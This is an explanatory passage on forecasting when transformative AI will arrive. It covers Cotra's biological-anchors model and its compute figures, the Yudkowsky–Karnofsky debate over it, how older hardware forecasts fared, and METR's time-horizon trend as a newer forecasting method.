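Cotra used six estimates, which she called biological anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives these figures:

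| Anchor | Median training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution: all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

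For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. A total of 10⁴¹ FLOP over roughly a billion years, or 3×10¹⁶ seconds, works out to about 3,000 FLOP/s per animal.

The neural-network anchors start from a model that uses about as much computation as a brain for each "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. For a reader, that is three or four words. The training computation is then:

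FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

Larger models need more examples. The middle term is the horizon length, which is roughly how long the model has to work before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better. This takes almost no time for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that learns to run a research project. Cotra didn't know which kind of task would matter, so she used three ranges: one second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years. She considered the horizon length the largest uncertainty in the forecast.

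The genome anchor assumes a model that does as much computation as a brain but has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes. It also assumes that each training example takes years.

To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra assumed that:

- the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years
- better algorithms halve the amount needed every two to three years
- after 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output.

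Cotra estimated about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* lists her alternative medians as 2040 with aggressive assumptions and 2090 with conservative ones.

Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines* in 2020 with a warning that her numbers were "very much in flux". In August 2022 she moved her own median estimate to 2040.

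### The lifetime anchor and real training runs

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to compare with existing machines. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s a brain performs:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher. One reason is that engineers' devices are often less efficient than nature's. Another is that a lower figure would imply that an AI on the scale of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had a good chance of being transformative, and AlphaStar clearly wasn't.

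The training computation of a language model is roughly six FLOP for each adjustable number and each token of text. This rule gives the first four values below, and the last is an estimate by Epoch AI:

| Model | Date | Training computation (FLOP) | Multiple of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3×10²³ | 0.3 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 9×10²³ | 0.9 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5×10²⁴ | 2.5 |
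| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8×10²⁵ | 38 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10²⁶ | 500 |

Training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP around the beginning of 2022. Grok 4's training run is among the largest with a published compute estimate, but companies now disclose little, so some later runs may be larger. A thousand B300 chips working at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days.

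PaLM, a Google language model, could not do everything an adult can, so training with 10²⁴ FLOP was not enough to reach human level with the methods and data of 2022. Carlsmith's figure for the brain could still be right, because a child starts with what evolution has built in and learns from seeing and acting as well as from words.

Training Grok 4 took 5×10²⁶ FLOP, a twentieth of Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor. But her anchors are for computation with 2020 algorithms, and newer algorithms achieve more with each operation. If efficiency tripled every year for five years, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is twelve times the lifetime anchor and about an eight-hundredth of the short-horizon one. By this estimate, the lifetime anchor was probably too low, since no change on the scale of the industrial revolution has followed yet.

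### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the whole approach in an imaginary dialogue. He pointed out that nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 W, because people know that brains and chips use energy differently. They also use computation differently, so he argued that knowing when computers will match the brain's total computation doesn't tell us when AGI will arrive either.

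A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can do only a few steps in sequence and has to do a great many at once. A chip can do billions of steps in sequence, so it might need far fewer operations for some jobs that take a brain an enormous number.

Yudkowsky wrote that the date depends on how much computation people can afford, how much they know about building AI, and how much computation that knowledge would require. Forecasters can graph only the first. Suppose a developer can afford 10²⁶ FLOP today, and this amount grows tenfold every two years. If human-level AI takes 10³⁴ FLOP, the wait is 16 years. If someone finds a method five years from now that takes only 10²⁸, the wait is five years. Forecasters cannot learn from the brain whether or when anyone will find that method.

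He doubted that Cotra's steady rate of algorithmic progress could account for such discoveries. That rate implied that programmers using 2006 methods could have matched professional Go players with 8 to 16 times as much computation as AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top player in 2016. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers, so he thought extra computation would not have made up for what they didn't know.

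Yudkowsky also noted that Cotra's date was thirty years away. The writer Charles Platt had observed decades earlier that people always predict that AI will arrive in about thirty years.

### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, agreed that nobody was likely to build transformative AI the way Cotra's calculation describes. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he argued that the calculation is still useful for setting limits. By the time a developer can afford an extremely wasteful method, someone will probably have used it or found a cheaper one. The date when the wasteful method becomes affordable is therefore a soft upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive.

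Karnofsky used the anchors to judge which probabilities were reasonable:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

He expected developers to be able to afford the largest imaginable neural-network runs by 2060 and, by 2100, as much computation as all animals in history had performed.

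Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) also answers the comparison with the brain's 20 W. He would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had improved steadily as its useful power increased, and if machines had begun to do what insects do at about an insect's power. He thought this was roughly true of computation. Yudkowsky read the same evidence differently. He thought that if Moravec had been right, the supercomputers of 1988 should have been better at matching a spider's sight and agility.

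Karnofsky thought past forecasts fitted Platt's joke only loosely. Also, if transformative AI does arrive around the middle of the century, "a few decades" was the correct forecast for much of the time that people were making it.

The exchange left unresolved whether computation alone can produce human-level AI. Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP is not strictly an upper bound, because nobody has shown that a program could produce a mind with that much computation. Karnofsky accepted that it might be prohibitively hard to give an AI enough practice at the most important tasks. A commenter on his reply argued that a huge supply of text happened to be available for training language models, and that nobody knows what the equivalent for general intelligence would be.

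Yudkowsky suspected that models like GPT-3 would level off at about the abilities he expected GPT-4 to have, not far above GPT-3's. Karnofsky thought similar models, with decades of improvement, were a strong candidate for transformative AI. Progress since then favours Karnofsky's view. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the largest change in method was to let models compute for longer before they answer, and nothing has replaced neural networks entirely. But Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's dates looked too late, although he had expected a new method to be a likely reason for AI to arrive sooner.

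### The record by late 2026

Forecasts of hardware have done better than forecasts of what it would achieve.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Moravec: a supercomputer with 10¹³ operations per second by 2010 | Japan's Earth Simulator passed this in 2002 |
| Moravec: supercomputers well above 10¹⁴ by about 2008 | IBM's Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008 |
| Moravec: 10¹⁴ for $1,000 in the 2020s | A $999 graphics card passed this in 2025, with 16-bit numbers |
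| Kurzweil: 2×10¹⁶ for $1,000 in 2023 | The same card reaches about a twentieth of this, even with 4-bit numbers |

Moravec's forecast for cheap machines came true for speed but not for memory. He thought a humanlike machine would need 100 terabytes, but Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card has 16 gigabytes, about six thousand times less.

Computers passed Moravec's first estimate of the brain's computing power in 2002 and his second by 2008, but for years afterwards they lacked the abilities that were supposed to follow, such as holding a sensible conversation. Readers disagree about how much this counts against him. Yudkowsky took *Mind Children* to predict human-level AI for about 2010, while others point out that the book expected a personal computer to match the brain only around 2030. Karnofsky treated the forecast as 2010 to 2020 and still called it impressive, because most people in 1988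 would have said that such machines were nowhere in sight.

Whether the remaining forecasts are on course depends on what "human-level" means. Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that by 2029 a computer will pass a Turing test, meaning that judges can't reliably tell it from a person in conversation. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California, San Diego, found that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, but in five-minute conversations, and the bet requires two-hour interviews. Moravec was thinking of robots, and no robot can do the full range of a person's physical work. Cotra's definition requires an effect on the whole world, and a machine could be able to do most jobs for years before it had that effect.

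Cotra's forecast is still open, but one of its main inputs has proved wrong. Alexander compared the growth rates in her model and in a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's later measurements. The forecasters had expected the computation for the largest training runs, adjusted for better algorithms, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year instead of the expected 1.3-fold.

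Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly test their improvements on a system that doesn't exist. She said she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

The predicted date depends heavily on the growth rate. The medium-horizon anchor's 3×10³⁴ FLOP is eleven orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's 3×10²³. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in 20 years, by 2040, and growth of 10.7-fold a year would close it in 11, by 2031. Cotra's own median was later because she expected growth to slow after 2025. John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model and got 2030.

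Alexander concluded that Cotra's method was sound and that one bad estimate had spoiled the date. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that the hard part was always estimating how much computation AGI takes, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong too. That last claim is premature because, although the faster growth rate has been measured, nobody will know how much computation AGI takes until a system clearly meets the definition.

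### What forecasters use now

Some forecasters have kept the structure of Cotra's model but dropped its comparisons with the brain. Kokotajlo, for instance, praised the model but replaced its anchors with his own estimates of the computation AGI would need.

Others extrapolate from what AI systems can do. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes about half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, guessed that AI could seriously speed up its own development once the horizon reached a few weeks to a few months.

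Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours in March 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. Systems would reach that horizon in early 2027 if it doubles every 89 days, or in early 2028 if it doubles every seven months.

These dates rest on closer evidence than Moravec's, because they start from tasks that machines have done, but they could still easily be wrong. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, most of which involve software. The target is also a guess, as it was for Moravec. If AI needs a horizon of a year instead of a month to run its own research, getting there takes 3.6 more doublings, or about ten months at the faster rate and two years at the slower one.
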